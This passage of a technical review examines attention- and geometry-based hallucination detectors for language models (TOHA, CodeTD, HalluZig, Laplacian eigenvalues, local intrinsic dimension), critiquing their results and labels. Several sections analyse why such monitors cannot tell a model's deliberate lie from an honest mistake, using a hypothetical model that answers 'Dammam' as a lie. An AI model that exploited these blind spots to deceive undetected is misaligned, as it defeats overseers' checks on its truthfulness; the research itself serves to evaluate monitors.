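d = (1/|R|) Σ (1 − w),

where R is the set of answer tokens and the sum runs over the edges of the forest. The score d lies between 0 and 1.

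Suppose the prompt has two tokens, p₁ and p₂, and the answer has two, a₁ and a₂, with these attention weights:

| Answer | Token | Weight on p₁ | Weight on p₂ | Weight on a₁ | Weight on a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | a₁ | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – |
| Grounded | a₂ | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ungrounded | a₁ | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.75 | – |
| Ungrounded | a₂ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

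In the grounded answer, a₁ joins the prompt through p₁ at distance 0.3 and a₂ joins through p₂ at 0.4. The forest has length 0.7, or 0.35 per token. In the ungrounded answer, the shortest edge joins a₁ and a₂ at 0.8. The pair then joins the prompt through p₁ at 0.85. The forest has length 1.65, or 0.825 per token.

Bazarova and colleagues adapted this measure from Manifold Topology Divergence, which Serguei Barannikov and others introduced in 2021 to compare two point clouds. The original version used loops, but the TOHA team chose components because a forest is easier to interpret. They had to prove the measure's properties again because attention distances need not behave like distances in space. One of these properties is stability, which means that if no attention weight changes by more than ε, the score per token changes by at most ε.

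The forest can also link answer tokens to each other, so the score doesn't measure only their distance from the prompt. Suppose a model invents a ten-token passage in which each token after the first puts a weight of 0.8 on the token before it. Nine edges of the forest then have length 0.2. Even if the only link to the prompt has length 0.85, the total is 2.65, or 0.265 per token, which is lower than the grounded answer's score in the table. In a head that mostly attends to the previous token, invented and quoted passages would score much the same, so the method depends heavily on which heads it uses.

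### Choosing the heads

For each head, TOHA computes the mean score of a set of hallucinated answers and subtracts the mean score of a set of grounded ones. It ranks the heads by this difference and averages the scores of the top N, choosing the N that gives the highest AUROC on validation examples. The 2025 version allowed up to six heads and the revised version up to ten, chosen with about 100 labelled examples. Bazarova and colleagues call the method training-free because it fits no classifier, but the choice of heads still depends on labels.

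With so few examples, a head could score well by luck. If all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B were useless and independent, the best would still be expected to separate 50 hallucinated answers from 50 grounded ones with an AUROC of about 0.69. Luck is unlikely to explain the results as a whole, though, because the team measured performance on separate test examples and the same heads kept appearing at the top. The team listed each model's four best heads on the question-answering and summary parts of RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs with human labels, and on the question-answering benchmark CoQA. Head 3 of layer 19 and head 19 of layer 8 in Mistral-7B were among the four on all three datasets, as were two heads in Llama-2-7B, and random choice would almost never produce this overlap.

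TOHA's ranking favours heads in which hallucinated answers have higher scores than grounded ones. In some heads the difference was negative, meaning that grounded answers were further from the prompt, and TOHA leaves those heads out. Its success therefore shows that some heads behave as the explanation predicts, but not that attention in general does.

### Results within a dataset

The first experiments covered five open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. In RAGTruth, human annotators had marked unsupported words, and Bazarova and colleagues counted a response as hallucinated if it contained any. For CoQA and SQuAD, another benchmark of questions about supplied passages, they generated new answers and had GPT-4o label them, after comparing its labels with those of human experts.

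For Mistral-7B, the AUROC was 0.96 on SQuAD and 0.89 on CoQA, but only 0.60 on CNN/DM, where the task is to summarise news articles.

The averaging probably explains part of the gap. A short answer is usually supported or unsupported as a whole, but one invented phrase can make a long summary count as a hallucination. If supported tokens contribute 0.35 each and invented ones 0.85, a four-token answer that is entirely invented scores 0.85, while a 100-token summary with five invented tokens scores 0.375, barely above the 0.35 of a summary with none. This fits the measurements from the best heads of Mistral-7B, where the mean scores of hallucinated and grounded answers differed by roughly 0.2 on CoQA but only about 0.03 on RAGTruth summaries. Scoring each sentence separately might work better for summaries than scoring the whole text.

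Very short answers raise a different problem, because TOHA ignores the attention weights that helped select the answer's first token. The model predicts that token from the hidden state of the prompt's last token, so those weights are between prompt tokens, and TOHA sets all distances between prompt tokens to zero. If the whole answer is the single token "Riyadh", the forest has one edge, and the score is 1 minus the largest weight that "Riyadh" places on any prompt token, which captures essentially no topology. The model computes that weight after choosing "Riyadh", so it didn't influence the choice. The weight can still be informative, because a head may link the word to an earlier occurrence in the document.

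The forest seems to extract more information from attention maps than earlier topological features did. Bazarova and colleagues trained a simple classifier on graph properties, as previous studies had done, but it was not accurate enough to be useful for detecting hallucinations. The important change may be that TOHA treats the prompt and the answer as two separate groups of tokens. Kushnareva and colleagues' features describe the graph as a whole, so they can't distinguish an answer that is tightly linked to its source from one that is tightly linked to itself.

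TOHA also takes little compute because it needs only one answer to each question. The team found it about ten times faster than unsupervised detectors of comparable accuracy. They also compared it with a linear probe and tested it across datasets.

### Copying heads and the first token

The heads that TOHA selects are often copying heads, whose output raises the probability of the tokens they attend to. Suppose the document contains "Jeddah", which the tokenizer splits into "Jed" and "dah". Once the model has written "Jed" in its answer, a copying head can attend to "dah" in the document and make it the likely next token. The large attention weight on this prompt token gives the forest a short edge. When the model writes a name that the document doesn't contain, the head has nothing to copy.

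An attention head's weights must add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. In most language models, much of the unneeded attention goes to the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), a study of information flow in these models, traces this to the order of processing. Every later token can attend to the first one, but the first has nothing before it to attend to, so it provides a stable place for unneeded attention. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks also keep the model from mixing the information in different tokens too much. On this view, a head that attends to the first token is mostly inactive. However, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work in which the sink carries structured information about the whole input and influences the output.

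Bazarova and colleagues found that tokens in ungrounded answers attend more to the first token, as one would expect of copying heads with nothing to copy. This finding is hard to reconcile with their score. The first token belongs to the prompt, and they do not describe removing it from the graph, so strong attention to it should shorten the forest and make an ungrounded answer look grounded.

Whether it does depends on how strong that attention is. Ignoring links between answer tokens, each edge of the forest has length 1 minus the largest weight on any prompt token. Consider what a copying head might do with one answer token:

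| Answer token | Weight on the first token | Largest weight on another prompt token | Edge with the first token | Edge without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the document | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Invented, moderate sink | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Invented, strong sink | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

With a moderate sink, attention to the first token rises from 0.2 to 0.5, but the edge still becomes longer because the lost link to the document was stronger. The two findings are then compatible, although the sink hides part of the difference. With a strong sink, the invented token looks closer to the prompt than the copied one. Head selection would discard a head that usually behaved this way, since its hallucinated answers would score lower. It may also discard heads whose attention changes clearly when support is missing, but shifts to the sink.

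A simple test would be to remove the first token from the graph before computing the forest. A rise in AUROC would mean the sink had been obscuring the link to the document, and TOHA could probably use more heads. In many models the first token only marks the start of the text, so removing it would lose none of the document's content.

### From novelty to unfaithfulness

The way the score works supports only the claim that it detects departures from the supplied text. Bazarova and colleagues frame it more broadly, describing hallucination as generating factually incorrect content and presenting the topology of attention as an indicator of "factual reliability".

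By definition, a high score means that the answer's tokens have weak links to the prompt in the chosen heads, though, as already described, strong links within the answer and strong attention to the first token can each lower the score.

Whether weak links indicate new content depends on the kind of head. When a copying head links strongly to a document token, the answer usually reproduces that token, so weak links suggest that the answer contains material the document lacks. The score then measures novelty relative to the prompt. The finding that TOHA's best heads are often copying heads supports this interpretation, which would not apply to heads with other functions.

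Novel content is often unfaithful when the task is to answer from a document, and the high AUROCs on SQuAD and CoQA are consistent with that. But a faithful answer can contain novel content. If a document says a woman was born in March 1950 and died in June 2010, "60" is a faithful answer for her age at death, although the number appears nowhere in the text. An answer can also be unfaithful without adding any new words. If the document names Riyadh as the capital and Jeddah as a port, "The capital is Jeddah" copies its content words from the document but gets the relation wrong. A copying head might still link both "capital" and "Jeddah" strongly to the document.

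The calculation uses the attention weights between the tokens of the prompt and the answer, and never checks the answer against facts outside the text. The labels used to choose the heads come from tasks in which the supplied passage determines the right answer. Some CoQA passages are children's stories, so there are no outside facts for an answer to match. When the passage comes from an encyclopaedia, the faithful answer is usually also true, so a detector of unfaithfulness will look like a detector of falsehood unless the passage contains an error.

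The document that names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia shows the difference. If the score measures novelty, the four cases should have the following results.

| Case | Answer | Expected score | Faithful? | True? | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the error | Jeddah | Low | Yes | No | Not by itself |
| Corrects the error | Riyadh | High | No | Yes | No |
| Makes an honest mistake | Dammam | High | No | No | No |
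| Gives a deliberate wrong answer | Dammam | High | No | No | Yes |

On these four answers, the score would have an AUROC of 1 for detecting unfaithfulness but 0.33 for detecting falsehood, counting ties as half. The second value is low because the score ranks the false answer "Jeddah" below the true answer "Riyadh", so it would flag a model that corrected a mistake in the source text but not one that repeated it.

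It would reach 0.67 as a detector of deception, which is better than chance, even though it gives the lie and the honest mistake exactly the same score. It beats chance only because it scores the copied answer differently, and that answer is neither novel nor deceptive. An experiment on lying could produce a similar result if its honest answers came from a document and its lies did not.

These scores are predictions from the formula, and real attention may differ. A model might attend strongly to "Jeddah" even while correcting it, which would lower the correction's score. The chosen heads may also respond to a conflict between the document and what the model learned in training. Researchers could test these possibilities by replacing the answers in correct SQuAD passages with false ones and comparing models that copy the replacement with models that give the original answer.

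### Whether the attention graph can show that code is correct

*CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, September 2026) seems to challenge this conclusion. It uses a similar divergence to predict whether a program written by a language model works. A correct program usually contains a lot that isn't in its prompt. For example, if the prompt asks for a function that returns the length of a string, the code "return len(string)" doesn't appear in the request. A wrong program would contain just as much new material, so novelty alone should not distinguish correct programs from wrong ones.

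The team gave models programming problems from the HumanEval, MBPP and BigCodeBench benchmarks and labelled each program correct or incorrect by running the benchmark's tests. With the 7-billion-parameter models, they collected 25 programs per HumanEval problem, five per MBPP problem and one per BigCodeBench problem. Around 78% of the incorrect programs ran but gave wrong results, so checking the syntax would not have caught them.

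CodeTD takes six numbers from every attention head, each averaged per token. Two are forest lengths, one for joining the program to the prompt and one for joining the prompt to the program. Two more are the corresponding totals for loops, which arise when a path through the program connects two prompt tokens. The last two, which are not topological, are the weights that prompt tokens and program tokens place on themselves. An XGBoost classifier, which combines many small decision trees, learns from these numbers which programs passed. The team always tested it on problems that were not in its training data.

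Across five models with about 7 billion parameters, CodeTD's AUROC was 0.79 to 0.86 on HumanEval, 0.81 to 0.83 on MBPP and 0.68 to 0.84 on BigCodeBench. In most cases CodeTD did better than LapEigvals, the best of the competing attention methods, which uses the eigenvalues of attention graphs. LapEigvals did better for StarCoder2-7B on BigCodeBench (0.853 against 0.837), though only 5.9% of those programs were correct.

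The table gives AUROCs on HumanEval for four of the models. "Self-attention only" is CodeTD without its topological features, and the last column gives the best result when the attention maps for the same programs came from a different model.

| Model that wrote the code | Program length | TOHA | Self-attention only | CodeTD | CodeTD with another model's attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-7B | 0.589 | 0.733 | 0.834 | 0.825 | 0.917 |
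| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.585 | 0.764 | 0.842 | 0.864 | 0.890 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.573 | 0.721 | 0.800 | 0.816 | 0.877 |
| Magicoder-S-DS-6.7B | 0.522 | 0.667 | 0.794 | 0.793 | 0.812 |

TOHA's forest score was well above chance for all four models, so the link between prompt and answer carries some information about correctness even when the task isn't copying. But most of CodeTD's advantage over TOHA comes from self-attention weights rather than topology. These weights alone did about as well as the full detector for StarCoder2 and Magicoder, and adding forests and loops raised the AUROC by only about 0.02 for the other two models. The largest gain on HumanEval, from 0.755 to 0.813, was for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Self-attention is related to the forest, because weight that a token places on itself is not available for links to the prompt, but it can be measured with just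 an average.

Some of the signal also comes from the problem rather than the generated program. Voronkova and colleagues list 15 individual features that predict correctness well in several programming languages, and nine of them measure the prompt's average self-attention. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the prompt's attention weights are fixed before the model writes any code and are identical for all 25 programs written for a HumanEval problem. Such a feature can show that a problem is hard, but it can't distinguish a correct solution from an incorrect one to the same problem. One of these features in StarCoder2 had an AUROC of 0.71 on HumanEval in Python and 0.78 on the same problems in Go.

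The attention maps also contain information about whether a particular program works, beyond how hard the problem is. The team used CodeTD to choose one program from the several written for each problem, which removes any advantage from knowing the problem's difficulty. On HumanEval, this raised the share of correct programs from 39.1% to 56.7% for DeepSeek-Coder and from 28.6% to 43.3% for StarCoder2. For Magicoder, which already solved most problems, the share rose only from 72.5% to 74.3%. On MBPP, the gains were between 3 and 10 percentage points.

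It is less clear what this information represents. Voronkova and colleagues suggest that a model makes mistakes when its attention drifts away from the prompt. To test this, they masked half the tokens in the middle of each HumanEval prompt. The share of correct programs fell from 25.9% to 15.0% for CodeLlama-7B, while the share with valid syntax fell only from 92.0% to 90.3%. But masking also removes part of the task description, which could cause more mistakes even if the model attended fully to what remained. The experiment confirms that the prompt matters, but it doesn't show that ordinary errors come from inattention to it.

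The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the effect. By its definition, a high divergence means the program and prompt are far apart, yet one passage associates a low divergence with code that has drifted from the request. It also argues that loops should close quickly in correct programs, but in its example, correct programs have more and longer 1-bars. XGBoost can learn either direction separately for each head, so a high AUROC doesn't show that correct programs are closer to their prompts. TOHA tests that idea more strictly, because its rule always counts a higher score as evidence of hallucination.

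For all four models in the table, CodeTD predicted errors best when it used the attention maps of a different model, which is evidence against the interpretation that it detects what the model that wrote the code knows about its own errors. Magicoder's maps predicted StarCoder2's errors with an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.825 for StarCoder2's own. Magicoder had no part in writing those programs, so its attention can only reflect how a capable model processes the finished text. In this respect, CodeTD is more like a code reviewer than a lie detector. A stronger reviewer can do better without any access to attention. When the team asked DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, whether MBPP programs were correct, its answers gave an AUROC of 0.899, compared with 0.812 for CodeTD. Combining the two gave 0.932.

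CodeTD weakens the idea that attention graphs can measure only novelty. Two programs can be equally new and equally relevant to the request while only one works, and CodeTD can often identify which. But the tests define correctness by what the prompt asks for, so CodeTD still predicts a kind of faithfulness, to a specification instead of a source. Suppose a prompt asks for the area of a circle and wrongly gives the formula as 3πr². If the tests follow the prompt, a program that uses 3πr² passes and one that uses the correct formula, πr², fails. A classifier trained on such labels would learn to rate the program that repeats the mistake more highly, just as TOHA would with "Jeddah".

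## Changes in attention between layers and factual errors

TOHA and CodeTD measure each attention map separately, so neither shows whether a link between two tokens lasts from one layer to the next. HalluZig, which Samaga and colleagues released in January 2026 and presented at a computational linguistics conference that March, tracks how these links change between layers. The team reasoned that a model drawing on relevant evidence should attend to it consistently through many layers, and that its attention should drift towards irrelevant tokens when it makes something up.

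### How HalluZig works

HalluZig averages the attention maps of all the heads in a layer, which reduces the 1,024 maps of Llama-3-8B to 32. It turns each averaged map into a graph by keeping the strongest 10% of the weights as links between tokens. It then inserts the union of each pair of neighbouring graphs between them, so 32 layers give a sequence of 63 graphs.

Zigzag persistence then gives each loop a bar that runs from the layer where the loop forms to the layer where it breaks. The tokens are the same in every layer, and Samaga and colleagues expect the informative changes to be in the loops, so they use only these 1-bars. They treat bars that last fewer than five layers as noise and discard them.

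The method converts the remaining bars into a persistence image, a Betti curve or a single entropy value. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees fitted to random samples of the training data, then classifies the text as hallucinated or not. Persistence images usually gave the best results, and the scores below come from them unless stated otherwise.

Averaging the heads makes the computation manageable, but it can hide the heads that matter. If one copying head puts a weight of 0.7 on a word in the source document and the other 31 heads put 0.01 on it, the average is about 0.03. TOHA's results suggest that a handful of heads carry much of the signal. Samaga and colleagues list the averaging among their method's limitations.

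### What a lasting loop means

A loop appears because the graph ignores the direction of attention. Attention in these models only runs from later tokens to earlier ones, so it can't go round in a circle, although Samaga and colleagues suggest that a loop could be a stable structure that reinforces a concept or a "flawed, circular" path of reasoning. In "New Orleans is in", for example, the words "New", "Orleans" and "in" form a loop if "in" attends strongly to both of the others and "Orleans" attends strongly to "New". The loop means only that there are two routes from "in" to "New", one direct and one through "Orleans".

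A loop lasts from layer 10 to layer 15 only if every link in it stays among the strongest 10% in all six layers. Long bars therefore measure how stable the strong links are. In some cases they do little more than count those links. If every token keeps a strong link to the first token, as often happens with attention sinks, each lasting link between two other tokens adds exactly one lasting loop. Samaga and colleagues did not test whether simply counting the surviving links would work as well as the barcode.

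The HalluZig paper hypothesizes that factual statements produce loops that persist over many layers, while hallucinations produce "numerous, short-lived, and structurally unstable cycles". It treats the method's accuracy as confirmation that the two kinds of text leave distinct signatures. The accuracy does support that general claim, but it doesn't show which kind of text has the more persistent loops. The random forest used to classify the text would be just as accurate if hallucinations had them.

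The filter removes the short-lived loops that are supposed to mark a hallucination before they reach the classifier, which makes the specific hypothesis even harder to test. When the team raised the minimum length from 5 layers to 7, 9 and 11, the AUROC for persistence images stayed between 0.72 and 0.74, so the images' signal evidently doesn't depend on short loops. It might still come from a shortage of long loops, which would fit half of the hypothesis.

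The only direct comparison uses persistence diagrams for three hallucinated and three sound passages, chosen at random. The team describes the diagrams as visually different. A proper test would compare the number and length of all loops, including short ones, across many hallucinated and sound passages of similar length.

### Simpler measurements of the same maps

Two of the methods that Samaga and colleagues compared with HalluZig use attention maps without topology. Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues proposed the simpler one, an attention score, in *LLM-Check*. The score averages the logarithm of each token's attention weight on itself over the text, then sums these averages across all the heads in a layer. It requires no training, but someone has to choose the layer.

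Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, also accounted for the attention that each token receives from later ones. They suspected that hallucinations involve bottlenecks in the flow of information, so they used the Laplacian, a matrix for studying flow through networks. For an attention map A, their Laplacian is L = D − A, where D is a diagonal matrix whose entry dᵢ is the average attention weight that token i receives from itself and all later tokens.

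Eigenvalues are numbers that characterise a matrix and usually take some work to compute. Here they can be read directly from the diagonal, because tokens attend only backwards and all entries above the diagonal are therefore zero. The eigenvalue for token i is

λᵢ = dᵢ − aᵢᵢ,

where aᵢᵢ is the weight the token places on itself. Take a text of three tokens with these weights:

| Token | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 | Eigenvalue |
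|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | – | – | 0.70 − 1.0 = −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | – | 0.35 − 0.2 = 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 − 0.2 = 0 |

Token 2 has a positive eigenvalue because token 3 attends to it more than token 2 attends to itself. The calculation uses the same attention graph as a topological method would, but it only compares averages and does not use clusters or loops.

Binkowski and colleagues combine up to 100 of the largest eigenvalues from each head in every layer. They compress the result to 512 numbers and fit a logistic regression. They tested this on three models' answers to six sets of questions, and it usually beat the other attention methods they tried.

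Their experiments also show how much difference training makes. On answers by Llama-3.1-8B to NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, the untrained attention score had an AUROC of 0.556. When the team kept the same measurement separate for each head and fitted a classifier to it, the AUROC rose to 0.793. HalluZig is also trained, but on two of its four datasets Samaga and colleagues compared it only with methods not fitted to them, chiefly the attention score. Some or all of its lead on those two datasets could come from training rather than from loops.

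### Results on four datasets

The four datasets differ in what they count as a hallucination. FAVA's labels come from *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai et al., 2024), in which students checked responses by ChatGPT and two Llama-2 chat models against evidence from the web. The labels mostly mark false statements, but they also mark opinions and claims that no source confirms. For example, "Lionel Messi is the best soccer player in the world" counts as a hallucination.

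RAGTruth's labels record whether a response is faithful to its source. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) told annotators to mark information that the source doesn't mention, such as the name of a local officer, even if it may be true. Samaga and colleagues used the dataset's model-written summaries of news articles.

Samaga and colleagues generated their own answers for NQ-Open and TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and had GPT-4o-mini label them. They instructed it to answer "hallucination" if a response "introduces facts not in the best answer". GPT-4o-mini could therefore label a correct response a hallucination because it included an extra true detail.

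The table gives AUROCs for persistence images. The HalluZig paper's main text reports the best of several runs with different random seeds, and an appendix gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

| Dataset | Model | HalluZig, best run | HalluZig, mean ± standard deviation | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAVA | Llama-2-7B | 0.821 | 0.787 ± 0.034 | 0.723 (attention score) |
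| FAVA | Llama-3-8B | 0.826 | 0.789 ± 0.027 | 0.682 (attention score) |
| FAVA | Vicuna-7B | 0.833 | 0.792 ± 0.034 | 0.717 (attention score) |
| RAGTruth summaries | Llama-2-7B | 0.734 | Not given | 0.542 (attention score) |
| NQ-Open | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.730 | 0.683 ± 0.026 | 0.748 (Laplacian) |
| NQ-Open | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.712 | 0.673 ± 0.022 | 0.693 (Laplacian) |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.733 | 0.659 ± 0.041 | 0.589 (Laplacian) |
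| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.641 | 0.621 ± 0.023 | 0.539 (Laplacian) |

The means are a fairer comparison than the best runs, because which run scores highest is partly a matter of luck. HalluZig still clearly outperforms the attention score on FAVA by this measure. But the paper's percentages imply a test set of only 92 passages, so a single AUROC has a margin of error of about ±0.08. Samaga and colleagues also took the attention score's results from Sriramanan and colleagues, who computed them on a different, balanced sample of FAVA.

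On NQ-Open with Llama-3.1-8B, the Laplacian method did better than even HalluZig's best run. With Llama-3.2-3B, it did better than HalluZig's mean but worse than its best run.

HalluZig's largest lead over the Laplacian method is on TruthfulQA, where the data are weakest. GPT-4o-mini sorted the 817 answers into what appear to be 711 hallucinations, 91 correct answers and 15 refusals. The test set was a fifth of the data, so it would have contained about 18 correct answers. With so few, the margin of error on an AUROC is more than 0.1.

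The Laplacian method also did much better in its original tests, where Binkowski and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.827 on NQ-Open and 0.829 on TruthfulQA for Llama-3.1-8B. Samaga and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the labels, because the earlier team's judge labeled about 250 TruthfulQA answers correct. The two teams also generated answers at different temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

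Yet six of the twelve comparison scores in their table match the earlier paper's to three decimal places, including the 0.693 for Llama-3.2-3B on NQ-Open. Samaga and colleagues write that they ran these methods themselves, but so many exact matches would be very unlikely if they had generated and labeled new answers. Some of the comparisons therefore probably use scores that were computed on different answers from HalluZig's.

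The choice of summary mattered most on RAGTruth. Persistence images reached 0.73 to 0.75 and Betti curves 0.68 to 0.71, but entropy was near chance, at 0.51 to 0.53. Entropy ignores where each bar begins, so the useful information in these summaries may lie in which layers the loops occupy. The hypothesis about short and long loops doesn't address which layers they occupy.

### Whether the changes between layers matter

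To test whether the changes between layers matter, Samaga and colleagues built a second version of HalluZig that computes ordinary persistent homology in each layer separately. The original scored higher on every metric, with an advantage of 12.78% in F1. A detector has a high F1 when it flags most hallucinations and few sound texts. The team concludes that the crucial signal lies in how attention changes between layers rather than in any single layer.

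The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that zigzag barcodes work better than this particular set of static barcodes. The Laplacian method is also static, because it computes each eigenvalue from one map in one layer, and it did at least as well as HalluZig on NQ-Open. It also keeps the heads separate. A stronger test of the team's conclusion would use the same heads and classifier for static and zigzag features.

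Samaga and colleagues also tested HalluZig using only the earlier layers. For Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B on FAVA, the first 70% of the layers (about 22 of 32) gave more than 98% of the F1 score achieved with all layers. But a useless detector can also have a high F1. About 56 of the 92 test passages seem to have contained a hallucination, so flagging every passage would give an F1 of 0.76, which is more than 90% of HalluZig's score.

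The team infers that a hallucination takes shape fairly early in the model's reasoning rather than at the last minute. The experiment can't show when a hallucination forms, because Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B only processed FAVA passages that another model had already written. It does show how many of their layers the classifier needs, which could save computation.

### What other models can detect in the same text

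Samaga and colleagues also tested HalluZig on the RAGTruth summaries by having other models read the text in place of the one that wrote it. The AUROC was 0.734 with attention maps from Llama-2-7B, which they describe as the generator, 0.729 with maps from Llama-2-13B, and 0.745 with maps from Mistral-7B.

It's unclear which model read which summaries. The attention scores printed beside these results match those of Sriramanan and colleagues, who used Llama-2-7B as the reader throughout and varied the writer. Samaga and colleagues may have misdescribed their set-up or placed results from two set-ups side by side. Either way, a model reading text it didn't write did about as well as one reading its own.

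The attention score is also no better at detecting errors when it comes from the model that wrote the text. Llama-2-7B's attention maps gave an AUROC of 0.54 on its own summaries, compared with 0.60 on Llama-2-13B's and 0.64 on GPT-4's, although the GPT-4 sample had only about 54 summaries. CodeTD produced similar results for programs, with another model's attention often predicting errors better than that of the model that wrote them.

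These results matter for any claim that HalluZig detects what a model believes. A substitute model's attention maps depend only on the text and the substitute itself, so the beliefs of the model that wrote the text can affect them only through the words it chose. Suppose one model answers "Dammam" because it is mistaken about the Saudi capital, and another gives the same answer to the same question as a lie. If a third model reads both exchanges, its attention maps will be identical, and HalluZig will give the mistake and the lie the same score.

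The writer's own attention maps could contain more information than a substitute's, because they also reflect the instructions and knowledge that led to the answer. If they contained a strong signal of the writer's belief, and HalluZig could detect it, they should have given a higher AUROC than the substitute's maps. They didn't, but this is weak evidence about lying because the summaries in RAGTruth were not meant to deceive.

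The reader and the writer may have learned the same facts. Llama-2 and Mistral probably learned from much of the same public text, so both may represent "The capital of Saudi Arabia is Dammam" as false. If so, the reader's attention would reflect what it has learned, which would often match what the writer has learned. Sriramanan and colleagues make a similar assumption when they argue that models respond differently to false statements because they learned the true version in training. The signal could then still track truth, as far as the reader has learned it, but it would not reveal whether the writer was sincere.

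For the RAGTruth summaries, the score may not depend on the reader's knowledge of the facts. If the reader receives the news article along with the summary, it can respond to a mismatch between the two. The FAVA passages come without a source, so they are a better test of whether the reader's knowledge matters. If it does, a more knowledgeable reader should score higher on them. Llama-3-8B is newer and was trained on far more text than Llama-2-7B, yet its mean AUROC was 0.789, compared with 0.787 for the older model. The small test set could hide a modest difference, but the result does not support the idea that the reader's knowledge drives the score.

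An experiment could separate the two explanations by training a writer on invented facts absent from the reader's training data, then having it state some correctly and others incorrectly in similar wording. If the detector relies on the reader's knowledge, it should do no better than chance. If the detector still worked, it would have to be using something in the writing itself, such as vaguer phrasing or more unusual names.

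## The shape of hidden states in truthful and untruthful answers

TOHA, CodeTD and HalluZig start from attention maps, but the information that passes between tokens is in the hidden states. A single hidden state has no shape, so a method for evaluating one answer has to compare that answer's hidden state with those of other answers. To evaluate one question, a method can use the hidden states of all its tokens.

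### Local intrinsic dimension

Hidden states may occupy only a few of the thousands of dimensions available to them, much as a crumpled sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room. The local intrinsic dimension (LID) of a point is an estimate of how many independent directions the data around it spread in.

The estimate depends on how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours inside. On a surface it quadruples the number, and in m dimensions it multiplies it by 2ᵐ. The higher the dimension, the more the neighbours crowd towards the edge of the radius. For distances Q₁ ≤ Q₂ ≤ … ≤ Q_T to the T nearest neighbours, Levina and Bickel's formula of 2004 gives

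m = [ (1/(T − 1)) Σ ln(Q_T / Qⱼ) ]⁻¹,

where the sum runs from j = 1 to T − 1.

Suppose the three nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 4. The logarithms are ln(4/1) = 1.386 and ln(4/2) = 0.693. Their mean is 1.040, and m is the reciprocal, about 0.96, which is close to the dimension of a line. For distances 3, 3.5 and 4, the logarithms are 0.288 and 0.134, their mean is 0.211, and m is about 4.75. Three neighbours are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the arithmetic is the same with 500. Because m depends only on the ratios between distances, doubling every distance leaves it unchanged, whereas it would double the length of every bar in a barcode.

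A point can also have a high LID simply because it is far from all the others. If its nearest neighbours are at distances 10, 10.5 and 11, m is about 14, whatever the shape of the data. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) proves that, in the strict sense, the dimension of hidden states is zero, because finite prompts can produce only separate points. The estimate therefore describes how a sample of points is spaced at a chosen scale, and it changes with the sample size and the number of neighbours.

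LID is a geometric measure because it counts local directions of variation, while homology counts components and holes. A filled disc and a solid ball both have one component and no loops, but their dimensions are 2 and 3. A circle and a line segment both have dimension 1, but only the circle has a loop.

Barcodes do contain information about dimension, which can be found by measuring how the total bar length changes as more points fill the same region. If 100 points lie evenly along a segment of length 1, the finite 0-bars have a total length of 1, and 400 points give the same total. A 10 by 10 grid filling a unit square has 99 finite 0-bars, each 1/9 long, for a total of 11. A 20 by 20 grid gives 21. For n points in d dimensions, the total grows roughly as n^(1 − 1/d), so d can be estimated from the growth rate. *Short-PHD* (2025) recognises machine-written text using the persistent homology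 dimension, which is calculated from bar lengths in this way.

### From a promising result to near chance

Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proposed that truthful answers have a lower local intrinsic dimension than untruthful ones. They generated 2,000 answers for each of four question sets with Llama-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. For each answer, they took the last token's hidden state in one layer and measured the distances to its 500 nearest neighbours among the answers to the same question set. They counted an answer as truthful if its ROUGE-L score against the reference was at least 0.5.

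The method fits no classifier. With a version of the formula that corrects for uneven density, and no examples in the prompt, its mean AUROC was 0.746 for the smaller model and 0.764 for the larger one. Semantic entropy reached 0.694 and 0.736, and a trained classifier of Azaria and Mitchell's type reached 0.614 and 0.618.

The explanation for this finding was weaker. Yin and colleagues reasoned that an untruthful answer mixes the human text of the prompt with the model's own, more complex text. But a truthful generated answer also continues a human prompt, so the mixture doesn't distinguish the two. *Short-PHD* reports that machine-written text has a lower dimension than human writing, which conflicts with the idea that the model's text is more complex, although its point clouds are made of the tokens in a single text. Yin and colleagues also found that average LID tended to rise along with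 accuracy as they trained a model to follow instructions, even though a high LID accompanied wrong answers within a single version of the model.

The measure may not be very local either. AUROC rose with the number of neighbours and peaked when they included nearly the whole collection. It also stayed between 0.72 and 0.77 when the neighbours came from a different question set. Both results suggest that the score depends less on the shape of the data around an answer than on how far the answer lies from most other answers.

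Although the neighbours can come from another dataset, a threshold chosen for one dataset probably won't work on another. In samples of 1,000, the basic formula gave averages of 9.4 for truthful and 12.4 for untruthful answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 14.5 and 16.6 on CoQA. A threshold of 11 would suit TriviaQA but would flag most of the truthful answers on CoQA.

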